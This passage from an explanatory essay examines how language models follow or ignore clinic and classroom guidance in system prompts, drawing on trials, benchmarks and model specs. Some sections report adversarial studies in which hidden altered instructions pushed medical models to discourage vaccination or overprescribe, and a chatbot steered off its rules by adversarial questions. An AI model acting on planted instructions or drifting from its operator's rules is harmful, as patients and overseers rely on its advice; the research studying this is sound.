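It is also uncertain whether the trial used exactly the same line. Agweyu and colleagues call the first study's tool "almost identical" to theirs, and they published the trial's prompt separately with its protocol. Both versions had severity thresholds and few-shot examples. The first study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Agweyu and colleagues report using a May 2025 release. Enrolment began in April, so the trial cannot have used that release for its first patients. The trial is therefore not a direct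 test of the prompt that Korom and colleagues printed.

### Two tutors built on the same model

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned whole classrooms at a high school in Turkey to one of three groups. The experiment took place in the autumn of 2023 and involved nearly a thousand pupils. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without any help.

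During practice, the first group had only their textbooks and notes. The second could also use GPT Base, a plain chat window connected to GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which had the same model and a similar chat window but a much more detailed prompt. For each problem, teachers had supplied the correct solution, pupils' common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The prompt also instructed the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

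Pupils who practised with GPT Base scored 48% higher on practice problems than pupils who used only textbooks, and those who practised with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. GPT Tutor's detailed prompt therefore prevented most of the harm, but it did not help pupils learn more than they would have without AI.

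The likely explanation is that many pupils used GPT Base to get answers and did less of the work themselves. They had the tool during practice but not during the exam, so the exam measured what they could do on their own. Penda's studies mostly measured clinicians while they had AI Consult. The clinicians' first attempts improved, the opposite of what happened to the pupils with GPT Base, but nobody removed AI Consult to test whether the improvement would last.

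This experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of what practitioners wrote, because both AI groups used the same model. But the GPT Tutor prompt both gave the model knowledge, in the form of solutions and common mistakes, and changed its behaviour by telling it to withhold answers. Without the teachers' solutions, GPT-4 solved the problems correctly only about half the time, so the solutions probably made it much more accurate. The instruction to give hints may have done more to protect exam scores, because accuracy alone would not stop pupils from copying answers. Testing two more tutors, one with only the instruction and one with only the solutions, would have separated the two effects.

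Current models are far better at mathematics than those of 2023, so they would probably need the solutions much less often. The prompt would still have to specify which mistakes are common in a particular class and that the teacher wants pupils to struggle with a problem before they see the answer. A new experiment with a current model might find a smaller gain from the solutions and a similar gain from the rest of the prompt.

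*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a more positive result from a physics course at Harvard, also in the autumn of 2023. Over two weeks, 194 students studied one topic in class and another at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, in an order assigned at random. Their scores improved more than twice as much from pre-test to post-test with the tutor as in class, and they typically spent less time on the lesson.

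The instructors wrote step-by-step solutions into the tutor's prompts to reduce errors, and they designed the sequence of questions to follow the same teaching principles as the class. But students using the tutor could also work at their own pace and ask as many questions as they liked, which is difficult in a full classroom. Kestin and colleagues did not include a group using plain GPT-4, so they could not tell how much the instructors' material contributed. The tests also came soon after each lesson, so they did not show whether students retained what they learned.

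### What the comparisons can isolate

Of these five studies, only the one in Turkey compared two prompts on the same model.

| Study | Model | What the researchers randomised | Can the effect of the guidance be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Clinicians within each clinic | No. The group with the tool also had alerts, training and coaching |
| Agweyu and colleagues (trial) | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | Clinical officers | No. The control group had no AI at all |
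| Abaluck and colleagues | o1-mini, September 2024 | Physicians' assessments of plans from before and after feedback | No. All the feedback came from one prompted model |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Classrooms | Partly. The model was the same, but the prompt added both knowledge and a rule against giving answers |
| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4 | Which week each student used the tutor | No. The alternative was a class, not a plain model |

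The Penda study lacked a comparison group of clinicians who received GPT-4o alerts with the same colours and output format but without the local facts and treatment rules in the prompt. If that group made as few errors as the group with the full prompt, the benefit would come mainly from the model and the interruption. This is quite possible, because the most necessary lines in the prompt, such as the one about Zefcolin, may apply to too few visits to change an average across thousands of patients.

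An average over all visits can therefore understate the value of a local fact. Suppose one line in the prompt prevents a wrong alert whenever a particular drug appears, which happens in one visit out of 200. The line changes only 0.5% of visits, so a trial of Penda's size would probably not detect its effect on patients. A test limited to visits with that drug could detect fewer wrong alerts using far fewer records, but it would not measure whether patients recovered sooner.

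## When models follow local guidance and when they ignore it

A line in the system prompt can improve an answer only if the model acts on it. Penda's instruction about malnutrition, for instance, may have made no clear difference in the trial because the model did not apply it. Whether a model should act on a line is a separate question, which is harder to answer when the line contradicts what the model learned in training.

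A conflict case is a question on which the local guidance and the model's built-in knowledge give different answers. Penda's rule on cotrimoxazole for urinary infections creates one if the model has learned to consider the drug a normal first choice. The model has to return one colour, so it can't follow both the rule and its built-in knowledge.

### How models learn to rank instructions

An LLM has to be trained to treat the instructions at the top of its input as binding. After its first stage of training, on books and web pages, it would treat the clinic's prompt as one more passage to continue. Developers later teach it which messages take priority, for instance by training it on conversations in which two messages conflict and rewarding the response that obeys the message with more authority. The model learns to rank messages by the role that the application has attached to each one.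 Because this is a learned habit and not a fixed rule in the software, it sometimes fails.

OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, which is part of the Model Spec it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's own rules rank highest, and guidelines, which are defaults that a model can drop if the context suggests it, rank lowest. A clinic's standing instructions rank below OpenAI's rules and above the user's messages.

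In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue this goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the applicable instructions, even when some people might disagree.

In its earlier Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey developers and users unless an instruction fell into specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion, meaning an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. A line that is merely mistaken about a clinic's equipment would not obviously fall into any of them. The 2026 version comes closer to this problem. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement in situations that instructions do not address. But it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and it applies the same approach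 to developers' instructions. As Mowshowitz reads it, the model should warn people that they are making a mistake and then let them make it. Penda's model has little room for such a warning, since it can return only a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Anthropic compares an operator to an employer whom the model trusts a good deal but not unconditionally. Like a new employee, Claude should follow an unusual instruction without an explanation if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt it deserves. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot direct it to work against them. Whatever the prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

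These rules fit commands better than facts. If the system prompt says "This clinic has no CT scanner" and a clinical officer types that one arrived this morning, the officer is supplying newer evidence, not disobeying an instruction. The operator presumably wrote the line so that patients would get scans where scans are possible, so a model that served this purpose would accept the correction. A model that always preferred the higher-ranked text would send the patient across the city for a scan the clinic could now do itself. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which suggests that the company also saw a need for more detail here.

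A model may not follow all of its developer's published rules. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). To measure the gap, OpenAI built 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of an earlier version of the spec, including the clause that a model must try to follow every applicable instruction. An operator still has to test its own prompt, because none of those clauses is about a particular clinic.

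### The argument for deference

The usual argument for having a model defer to local guidance is that practitioners know local facts the model cannot check, and the operator is accountable for the result.

Practitioners are most likely to be right about local equipment and stock. They are less likely to be right about treatment, where they may also pass on local habits and errors, such as prescribing antibiotics for colds. The person who writes the system prompt may also have misunderstood them. Practitioners' local knowledge is therefore a better reason for a model to accept a line about the clinic's scanner than a line about which drug to prescribe.

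Penda's model also cannot check what is in the storeroom. Anthropic lists limited knowledge of the deployment context among the common causes of unsafe or unhelpful model behaviour. Similarly, when it announced the constitution, the company said it wants Claude to put Anthropic's supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice ahead of more general helpfulness, because they often contain information that Claude lacks by default.

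A model can sometimes find evidence against a line in its system prompt. If the line says a clinic has no CT scanner, for example, a patient's record might include the report of a CT scan done there an hour ago. The model's built-in knowledge is also a reason to doubt a line that gives ten times the usual dose of a drug, because safe doses vary much less between clinics than equipment does.

The operator has accepted responsibility for the prompt in a way that a model cannot. An organisation that will take the blame has a reason to check the text and a good claim to decide how its tool behaves. However, accepting responsibility does not make the guidance correct, and it leads to improvements only if somebody notices the errors. When the advice is wrong, any harm falls on the patient, and the operator may never trace it to the prompt.

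Another argument for deference holds even if the guidance is no better than the model. If a model reliably follows its prompt, a wrong line tends to produce the same wrong answer each time, and staff who find the line can correct all later answers with one edit. If the model silently ignores some lines, staff cannot tell from the prompt what the tool will do, and an edit may change nothing. The drawback of reliably following the prompt is that a wrong line affects every clinic until somebody finds it.

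An operator who accepts all of these arguments still cannot tell from them how often the guidance is right when it conflicts with the model. The operator can express that rate as a simple calculation.

### When following the guidance improves accuracy

Assume that each question has one right answer. If the guidance and the model agree, following the guidance changes nothing, so only conflict cases matter. Let c be the share of all questions that are conflict cases. Let g be the share of conflict cases in which the guidance is right, and m the share in which the model's own answer is right. A model that always follows the guidance answers a share g of the conflict cases correctly, and one that always ignores it answers a share m correctly. The gain in overall accuracy from always following is therefore

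gain = c(g − m)

Suppose a clinic's assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which 200 are conflict cases, so c is 0.2. The guidance is right in 150 of these, the model is right in 40, and both are wrong in the other ten. The gain from following the guidance is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points, which means 110 more correct answers. At a second clinic, the guidance is right in 90 of the 200 conflict cases and the model in 100. The gain is 0.2 × (0.45 − 0.50) = −0.01, so following the guidance gives ten fewer correct answers, a drop of one percentage point.

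The gain can never be larger than c, however badly the model needs the guidance.

An operator also cannot estimate g from the share of lines that are true. A prompt might have 100 lines, 95 of them true. If 90 of the true lines match what the model would answer without them, they never cause a conflict. The other five true lines do, and so do the five false ones if the model would otherwise answer correctly. If every line comes up equally often, the guidance is right in half of the conflict cases and the model in the other half, so following the prompt yields no more correct answers than ignoring it.

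The same caution applies to m. A model that answers 95% of medical questions correctly may be wrong in nearly every conflict case about a clinic's equipment. Both values can also change after launch, g when the facts change and m when the operator switches models. The formula also counts every answer equally, but a clinic would rather have ten unnecessary referrals than one dangerous dose.

A model does not have to treat every line alike. Let r be the share of cases with right guidance in which the model follows it. Let w be the share of cases in which the model's own answer is right but it follows the guidance anyway. Compared with ignoring the guidance, the gain is

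gain = c(gr − mw)

If r and w are both 1, this is the earlier formula. If the model follows the guidance at random half the time, both are 0.5 and the gain or loss is halved. Selective following is worth more than that only if r is higher than w, which requires some ability to tell good guidance from bad. The table applies this to the two clinics.

| How the model treats the guidance | Correct answers in 200 conflict cases, first clinic | Correct answers in 200 conflict cases, second clinic |
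|---|---|---|
| Always ignores it | 40 | 100 |
| Always follows it | 150 | 90 |
| Follows 90% of right guidance and 40% of wrong (r = 0.9, w = 0.4) | 159 | 141 |
| Follows 80% of right guidance and 40% of wrong (r = 0.8, w = 0.4) | 144 | 132 |

At the first clinic, a model that overrules wrong guidance 60% of the time gets 24 answers right that it would have got wrong by following the guidance. If it also overrules 10% of the right guidance, it gets 15 other answers wrong, for a net gain of nine over a model that always follows guidance. If it overrules 20% of the right guidance, it gets 30 wrong, for a net loss of six. At the second clinic, a model with either error rate does much better than one that always follows guidance, because more of the guidance is wrong.

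An operator with accurate guidance needs a model that rarely departs from it. Experiments with deliberately wrong instructions give some idea of how often models follow bad guidance. Tests with instructions that models ought to follow give some idea of how often they follow good guidance, and several have found that they don't always do so.

### Definitions and rules that contradict training

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested three models on 30 short questions about logic and digital circuits. Some questions redefined a familiar symbol. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", but one question redefined it as "A or B" and asked the model to simplify AB + A′B, where + still means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct only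 under the usual definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition.

Claude failed on a different question, about a component called a NAND gate. A real NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, but the question defined it as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected this definition and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues count that as an error if the task is to follow the prompt. In an engineer's notes, though, the same sentence could easily be a mistake, and a model can't tell for certain whether it is a mistake or an odd local convention.

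The test is very small. The published percentages imply that only seven questions redefined something. Claude and ChatGPT each missed one of these, and Gemini missed two. For two of the models, the overall score also differs by one question from the sum of the category scores. The results show that recent models can ignore an explicit definition, but not how often they would do so in real use.

In both Penda's line about Zefcolin and the NAND question, the prompt contradicts what the name suggests. An operator with a line like this could test the model on a few records that mention the drug and check that it treats the drug as a cough syrup in each.

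*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a larger test of the same tendency, contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with instructions that go against habits models acquire in training. A model might have to write code without comments, give advice without bullet points or answer incorrectly on purpose. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 75.7%, and the weakest model, a small version of Qwen3, scored 30.4%.

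The overall scores are a poor guide to how a model would treat a clinic's prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on the questions that required wrong answers, which a clinic might consider a good thing. The benchmark's developers do not claim that its instructions are useful in practice, and compare them to IQ test puzzles, which measure an ability without resembling daily life.

The category closest to a conflict case is counterfactual answering, in which the model must answer within constraints that contradict the facts. Scores there ranged from 45.7% to 85.2%. The version of the large Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering scored 68.5%, and the version that answers directly scored 51.9%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

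Reasoning also helped in *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), which asked models who had won a penalty shoot-out in which two teams took five shots each. In some versions, a team scored by missing the net, or the team with the lowest score won. The counting is as easy as in ordinary football, so a wrong answer suggests that the model fell back on the usual rules or lost track of the new ones. The reasoning models answered every question correctly when they received only the rules. The other models averaged about 90%, and did worse when a change in scoring was combined with swapping the roles of the ball and the net.

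This matters for a clinic that chooses a model for speed, as Penda did with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning at length. A reasoning model might apply the clinic's less familiar rules more reliably but respond too late to be useful. The choice depends on how many of the rules contradict models' usual answers.

Accuracy fell when Albright and colleagues also gave the models three solved examples before the question, all under the same altered rules. They took the examples from questions that were harder for the models, which may have contributed. Earlier research that they cite also found that models can copy the pattern of examples instead of applying the rule behind them. Penda's few-shot examples have a different purpose, since they mostly show the output format and the boundary between yellow and red. The result is still a reason to test a prompt with and without its examples, especially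 if a clear written rule already covers the same point. Models do not ignore every rule that goes against their usual behaviour, since agents in the coding experiment by Zhu and colleagues nearly always followed a clear written one.

### Instructions that crowd each other out

A model may follow an instruction given alone but miss it among hundreds of others. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called IFScale, in which 20 models had to write a business report that included certain keywords, each counted as one instruction. With 500 keywords, the best model included only 68% of them. Models also tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list.

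Including a keyword is much simpler than applying a treatment rule, but the keyword test was harder in another way, because the model had to include all 500 keywords in the same report. In a clinic's prompt, most lines are irrelevant to any one patient, and the model only has to find and apply the few that matter. The 68% figure therefore does not predict how often a model would miss the line about Zefcolin in a long prompt.

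Small failure rates add up when many instructions apply at once. If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all of 50 instructions in only about 61% of its answers (0.99⁵⁰). An operator who checks whether the model followed the whole prompt will therefore get a worse result than one who checks each line separately. For a clinic, checking each line is usually more informative, because missing a dose matters more than exceeding a word limit.

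Each of Penda's five prompts probably contains dozens of instructions rather than hundreds. Splitting the guidance by stage of the visit helps keep the number low, because the model does not receive the treatment rules while it checks vital signs. A clinic that put everything into one prompt would repeat less but give the model more text to search for each answer.

This is another reason to leave out lines that repeat built-in knowledge, since they may make the model more likely to miss a line it needs.

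### Drift in long conversations

A model can also follow its instructions at first and depart from them later. As messages accumulate, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the model's input. The user's recent questions and the model's own replies may then influence the next answer more than the prompt does.

Waaler, Hussain and colleagues studied this in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (2025), using a GPT-4 chatbot for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers that drew its information from a manual written for them. Its instructions allowed it to go beyond the manual only on safe and relevant points. It then had to tell the user that the manual did not support the statement and encourage them to check it with a professional.

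The researchers talked to the chatbot until it began to drift into one of three other roles: expert on diet, social interaction or social activism. These roles are easy to slip into because the manual covers lifestyle, social life and stigma. From each of these points, another model asked four more questions designed to draw the chatbot further off course. The researchers ran these questions three times for each role, which produced 36 replies. Three human raters found only three of the 36 acceptable.

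A repeat of the test added a filter that checked every reply before the user would see it. One model compared the reply with the passage it cited, another looked for unsupported claims, and a third checked the tone and role. If a reply failed, another model rewrote it. With the filter, 29 of the 36 replies were acceptable. The filter also gave the chatbot feedback on its errors, so an early correction may have prevented later errors. On ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia, the filter issued two warnings, and the raters agreed with both.

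Every test conversation began after the chatbot had started to drift, and the questions were meant to make the drift worse, so the 33 failures in 36 replies without the filter don't show how often it would break its rules in ordinary use. The model tested, GPT-4, is also several generations old. The experiment is better evidence that a separate check can bring a drifting chatbot back to its instructions than of how often chatbots drift.

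The risk depends on how people use the assistant. A pupil may spend an hour with an AI tutor and gradually persuade it to reveal the answers a teacher told it to withhold. Penda's software avoids the problem because it starts a new conversation for each request.

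## What happens when the guidance is wrong

A model that reliably follows its system prompt also follows the mistakes in it. Different kinds of mistakes affect its answers in different ways.

The simplest kind of wrong guidance is a false fact. If a clinic's prompt states the building has a CT scanner when it does not, the model will recommend scans on site. Staff would notice the mistake the first time they read the advice.

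An overly broad rule is harder to notice because it is right for most patients. "Refer every patient with a head injury for a scan" suits serious injuries and fails only when a child comes in with a small bruise. A clinic that tests the prompt on typical cases will not find the problem.

When rules in the prompt contradict each other, which one the model follows may depend on the order of the lines, nearby examples or small details of the patient's record. The errors can therefore look random even though they come from the same fixed prompt.

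A faulty few-shot example can mislead a model because the model imitates it. If a sample record contains two errors and the sample answer mentions only one, the model may learn to overlook errors like the other. Someone checking the prompt for false statements would not catch this mistake, because it is an omission.

Finally, a correct rule can come with a wrong reason. A clinic that has never had a scanner might tell the model to refer patients elsewhere "because the scanner is being repaired". The referrals would be right, but the model might also tell a patient with a non-urgent problem to come back next week for a scan.

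### Wrong diagnoses in code repair

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong instructions affected five coding models. Every model tried to repair 538 short Python programs, each with a bug and a set of tests. The models attempted each program with a correct diagnosis of the bug, with an incorrect one and with none. The incorrect diagnosis pointed to a real part of the program, stated with complete certainty that the bug was there, and specified what to change.

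The table shows how many programs passed all their tests after the repair. The percentages come from the counts that Jaiswal and colleagues publish for each model.

| Model | Repaired with correct diagnosis | Repaired with incorrect diagnosis | Repaired only with the correct one | Repaired only with the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68 programs | 9 programs |
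| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% | 175 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% | 147 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% | 187 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | 118 | 34 |

The gap between the two diagnoses ranges from 11 to 30 percentage points, but it combines the benefit of a correct diagnosis with the harm of a wrong one. The attempts without a diagnosis help to separate these effects. Jaiswal and colleagues report that a wrong diagnosis was worse than none, although the caption to their chart limits this to the three open-weight models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen). For the other two models, a wrong diagnosis may have been no worse than none.

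One program was supposed to trace a path around a grid, but it crashed because of a misspelled method name. The incorrect diagnosis blamed the code that handles right turns. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that code and left the misspelling, and the result passed 5 of 99 tests. With the correct diagnosis, or with none, its version passed 30.

Jaiswal and colleagues then showed each model the same programs and incorrect diagnoses and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly said it did not. The researchers conclude that models follow instructions they know are wrong, and call this "blind obedience".

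That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The question directs the model's attention to the diagnosis, while the repair task directs it to the code, so a model may not have assessed the diagnosis while it was working. The researchers also describe no matching test with correct diagnoses, so a model that tended to answer "incorrect" to everything would have appeared just as good at spotting errors. And even GLM-5 repaired more than half of the programs despite the wrong diagnosis, so it often did not follow what it was told. Still, the experiment gives operators reason not to assume that a model will object to wrong guidance just because it can identify the error when asked.

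In a further test, the researchers took programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse and gave the models up to five more wrong instructions, which another model, GPT-5.1 Codex, wrote based on the current code. The models being tested also saw a failing test in every round, but they did not become more likely to depart from the instructions in later rounds. They then had up to five rounds to repair the code on their own, but most of the programs still did not recover.

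The models had already failed to repair these programs, so the programs were probably harder than average, and the low recovery rate can't be blamed on the bad instructions alone. More reasoning did not help in a test on 100 programs, but each response was limited to 5,000 tokens, and several models reached that limit before writing any code. The paper describes the original diagnoses as human-generated, but its appendix contains prompts for generating them, so it is unclear who wrote the diagnoses.

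Although a standing instruction about a clinic differs from a diagnosis of one bug, a wrong line in a clinic's prompt would probably share the features that made these diagnoses effective. It would be specific, confident and apparently written by someone who knows the clinic. The clinic would also have no tests to reveal the failure.

### Who supplies the false statement

A model may treat the same false text differently depending on which message contains it. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* with multiple-choice questions, such as which state was the first in the United States. A false paragraph argued for a wrong option, such as Virginia instead of Delaware. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the false answer, counting only questions it could answer correctly without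 the paragraph.

Researchers put a paragraph containing a false answer in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message marked as the model's own earlier reply. On one set of questions, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 48.1% of the time when the paragraph was in the same message as the question, 55.6% when it was in a separate user message and 27.6% when it was in the supposed earlier reply. Five of the six models accepted false text more often from a separate user message than from their own supposed reply.

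Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, seems to be part of the cause. Han and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after this training. Before it, all four were most susceptible to the message marked as the model's own, but afterwards three were most susceptible to the separate user message. Training a model to follow people's instructions may therefore also make it more likely to accept their claims as true.

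The researchers deliberately kept false text out of the system prompt, so the percentages do not show how often a model would accept a mistaken line in a clinic's prompt. Their system prompt also told the models to answer "based on the document", so a model that chose the false option was partly following instructions. Because developers train models to give the operator's text more authority than the user's, models may accept false statements in the system prompt at least as readily, but that needs a separate test.

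Some models did better when the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to use its own knowledge if the document appeared to be incorrect. On the same questions, GPT-4o's rate fell by 69% relative to its starting level and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, while the rates for the four small open-weight models barely changed. A clinic could add a similar warning about its own guidance, but the model might then also reject lines that are true but surprising, such as the note that Zefcolin is not a cephalosporin.

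### Explanations that mislead

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied coding agents that received a bug report with a plausible but wrong explanation. One report concerned a function that scores how well a program assigns labels. A user wanted the average score for a few selected labels and got the wrong number. The user thought this happened only when the selection included label 0, but the function ignored the selection altogether. An agent accepted the user's theory and added a special case for label 0, which left the real fault in place.

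The user had noticed a real problem, and if they had reported only the wrong number, the agent might have looked for the cause. Practitioners can make the same mistake when they explain their rules to an engineer, because people often know what works without knowing why.

To compare models, the researchers froze an agent's work just before such a decision and had each model choose the next step. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the wrong explanation had misled the model being tested. Among the models that completed the whole test, the share of cases in which they were misled ranged from 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49% for a small version of Qwen2.5. These figures are approximate because o4-mini agreed with human raters on only 76% of a sample from the full benchmark. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

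### False statements in medical prompts

Medical researchers have mostly studied false statements planted deliberately. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes the arrangement closest to a system prompt. The researchers took 1,200 patient notes and altered the instructions that a deployed tool would send with them, hidden from the tool's users. The changes were meant to make the model discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often, or recommend a long list of unnecessary tests.

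*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, includes a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues whose title calls models "highly vulnerable" to adversarial attacks during clinical decision support. The review classifies that study as unlike real-world use because the misrepresentation was intentional. A clinic's mistake is unintentional, but the model receives only the text, with no direct information about why it was written. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that a model can repeat or elaborate on false details in a prompt, whether the writer included them deliberately or by accident.

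*When helpfulness backfires* suggests why this happens. It treats honesty and helpfulness as separate principles for medical models and argues that too much emphasis on helpfulness can lead a model to comply when it should not. Following a clinic's instructions is normally helpful, so a model's tendency to be helpful makes correct guidance effective but mistaken guidance dangerous.

### Contradictions in Penda's prompts

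Penda's published prompts contain several lines that conflict with each other or go further than their writers probably intended. The clearest conflict is in the vital signs prompt, and it affects patients with a cough or trouble breathing whose record lacks an oxygen saturation or a respiratory rate. This omission is yellow in the list of severity thresholds, but under "Key Principles" it "triggers Red". The colour determines whether the clinician gets a pop-up or a bell that is easy to ignore.

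One of the few-shot examples supports red. In it, a four-year-old boy has a cough and difficulty breathing, and his record includes his oxygen saturation but not his respiratory rate. The prompt refers to three examples but contains four, so this may be one of those Penda added to make missing vital signs trigger red alerts. The yellow line may be left over from an earlier draft. GPT-4o probably returned red in most of these cases, because an example is hard to misread, but Korom and colleagues do not report how it rated them.

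The treatment prompt has a similar problem with cough syrup. Penda gives cough syrups as an example of prescriptions "of dubious value", which should be rated yellow, but the note on one syrup, Zefcolin, permits it for cough relief in adults and children over two. Both statements can be true, since a drug may be acceptable without doing much good. But the model has to choose one colour when an adult with a cold is prescribed Zefcolin, and two clinicians who write the same prescription could get different ratings.

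A smaller mismatch affects 12-year-olds. The vital signs prompt allows a missing blood pressure reading only for children under 12, but the physicians who graded the visits were told not to expect one for anyone under 13. The tool could therefore fault a clinician for a missing reading that the graders would accept.

### Rules that cover too much

The treatment prompt recommends nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as first choices for urinary tract infections in adults and pregnant women. Read literally, this covers both simple bladder infections and kidney infections. Penda treats the difference as serious in the diagnosis prompt, where one example returns red because a clinician has mistaken a kidney infection for a bladder infection. The example suggests hospital care or "a more aggressive antibiotic regimen".

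The two passages are in prompts for different stages of the visit, so the model never receives them together. When it reviews the treatment for a kidney infection, it has the broad rule but not the example that would limit it. GPT-4o may still object to a weak treatment from its built-in knowledge, but the rule gives it a reason not to.

The zinc rule also seems broader than intended. Under the heading on dehydration in young children, Penda tells the model that all cases should receive zinc, but in the example that follows, the reason for zinc is diarrhoea. The rule as written would cover a child who is dehydrated because a sore mouth makes drinking painful, though the likely result is only an unnecessary alert.

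Copying can also damage a correct rule. The dehydration rule gives one rate of intravenous fluid for babies under 12 months and another for older children. In the published version, other characters have replaced the "less than" and "more than" signs, so a reader cannot tell which rate is for babies. This probably happened in typesetting and not in the prompt that GPT-4o received, but a prompt writer who pastes a guideline from one program into another could introduce the same error without noticing.

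### Examples that leave something out

In the red example for investigations, a 45-year-old woman has severe chest pain that spreads to her left arm, and the clinician has ordered only a stool test. The sample answer recommends replacing the stool test with a heart tracing (ECG), a blood test for cardiac enzymes, or imaging to rule out a heart attack, but it does not mention sending her to a hospital. The list of clinic resources that Penda gave the graders includes neither an ECG nor a cardiac enzyme test, so it is unclear whether her clinic could do either. Red is the right colour, but a model that closely imitated the answer might recommend tests when the patient needs an urgent referral.

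In the yellow example for treatment, the clinician prescribed 125 mg of amoxicillin twice a day for a five-year-old with mild pneumonia. The sample answer corrects the length of the course and the missing supportive care but does not comment on the dose. The record also leaves out the child's weight, which a prescriber would normally use to check the dose.

The example alone does not show that the dose is wrong, but Penda's clinical staff could find out by checking it against the Kenyan paediatric protocol. If the dose were too low, this would be a more serious fault than any of the contradictions above, because the example would teach the model to accept an inadequate dose when reviewing a child's pneumonia treatment. That would conflict with Penda's general rules, which classify incorrect dosage as red and tell the model to follow Kenyan and WHO guidelines. The model would then have to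 follow either a general rule or a worked example of almost the same case.

### A reason that the model may extend

According to the treatment prompt, cotrimoxazole is not a first choice for urinary infections "due to its use in TB management". The prompt includes no source for this reason. The recommendation could be right even if the main reason were different, such as resistance in the bacteria that cause these infections. For an adult with a urinary infection, the model would give the same answer whichever reason is correct.

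The two reasons lead to different advice about other infections. If the reason is to save cotrimoxazole for tuberculosis patients, a model might object to using it for any other disease, but if the reason is resistance, it would object only when the bacteria were likely to be resistant. The clinician may also read the reason in an alert and repeat it to colleagues, so a wrong explanation could spread even if every prescription was correct. Anyone checking a prompt therefore has to check the reasons as well as the rules.

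Nobody has shown that any of these lines harmed a patient. The trial's reviewers judged 4.2% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, but that figure does not separate mistakes in the prompt from the model's own errors.

### Why one wrong line is worse than one wrong answer

A wrong line in a system prompt can affect every visit to which it applies, whereas many of the mistakes a model makes without local guidance affect only one visit. Suppose Penda's prompt contained a false statement about a drug that clinicians prescribe in one visit out of 200. The statement would be relevant to about 2,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. If one of Penda's hundred or so clinical officers held the same false belief, it would affect only about 20 visits a year.

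A second opinion also becomes less useful. A clinician who doubts the advice might ask a colleague, who checks the case with the same tool and gets the same answer. The agreement looks like independent support, even though both answers come from one sentence in the prompt. A patient who goes to another Penda clinic could run into the same error.

The line also has the operator's authority. Models tend to give it priority over the user's messages, so a clinical officer who writes a correction in the notes may not change the model's advice. The officer receives that advice through their employer's software, sometimes in a pop-up they have to acknowledge. Penda's coaching on unresolved red alerts would add to the pressure to comply, because it would also count alerts that a clinician had rightly ignored.

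One edit to the prompt can fix every later answer, but somebody has to find the error first. They may notice it if it keeps causing strange alerts, but an error that makes the tool return green leaves no such pattern to notice.

### Whether a professional would catch the mistake

Supporters of these tools often reply that a professional checks the output. AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinician, who may know the clinic better than whoever wrote the prompt. If the tool recommends a scan that the clinic has no machine for, the clinician will soon notice the error.

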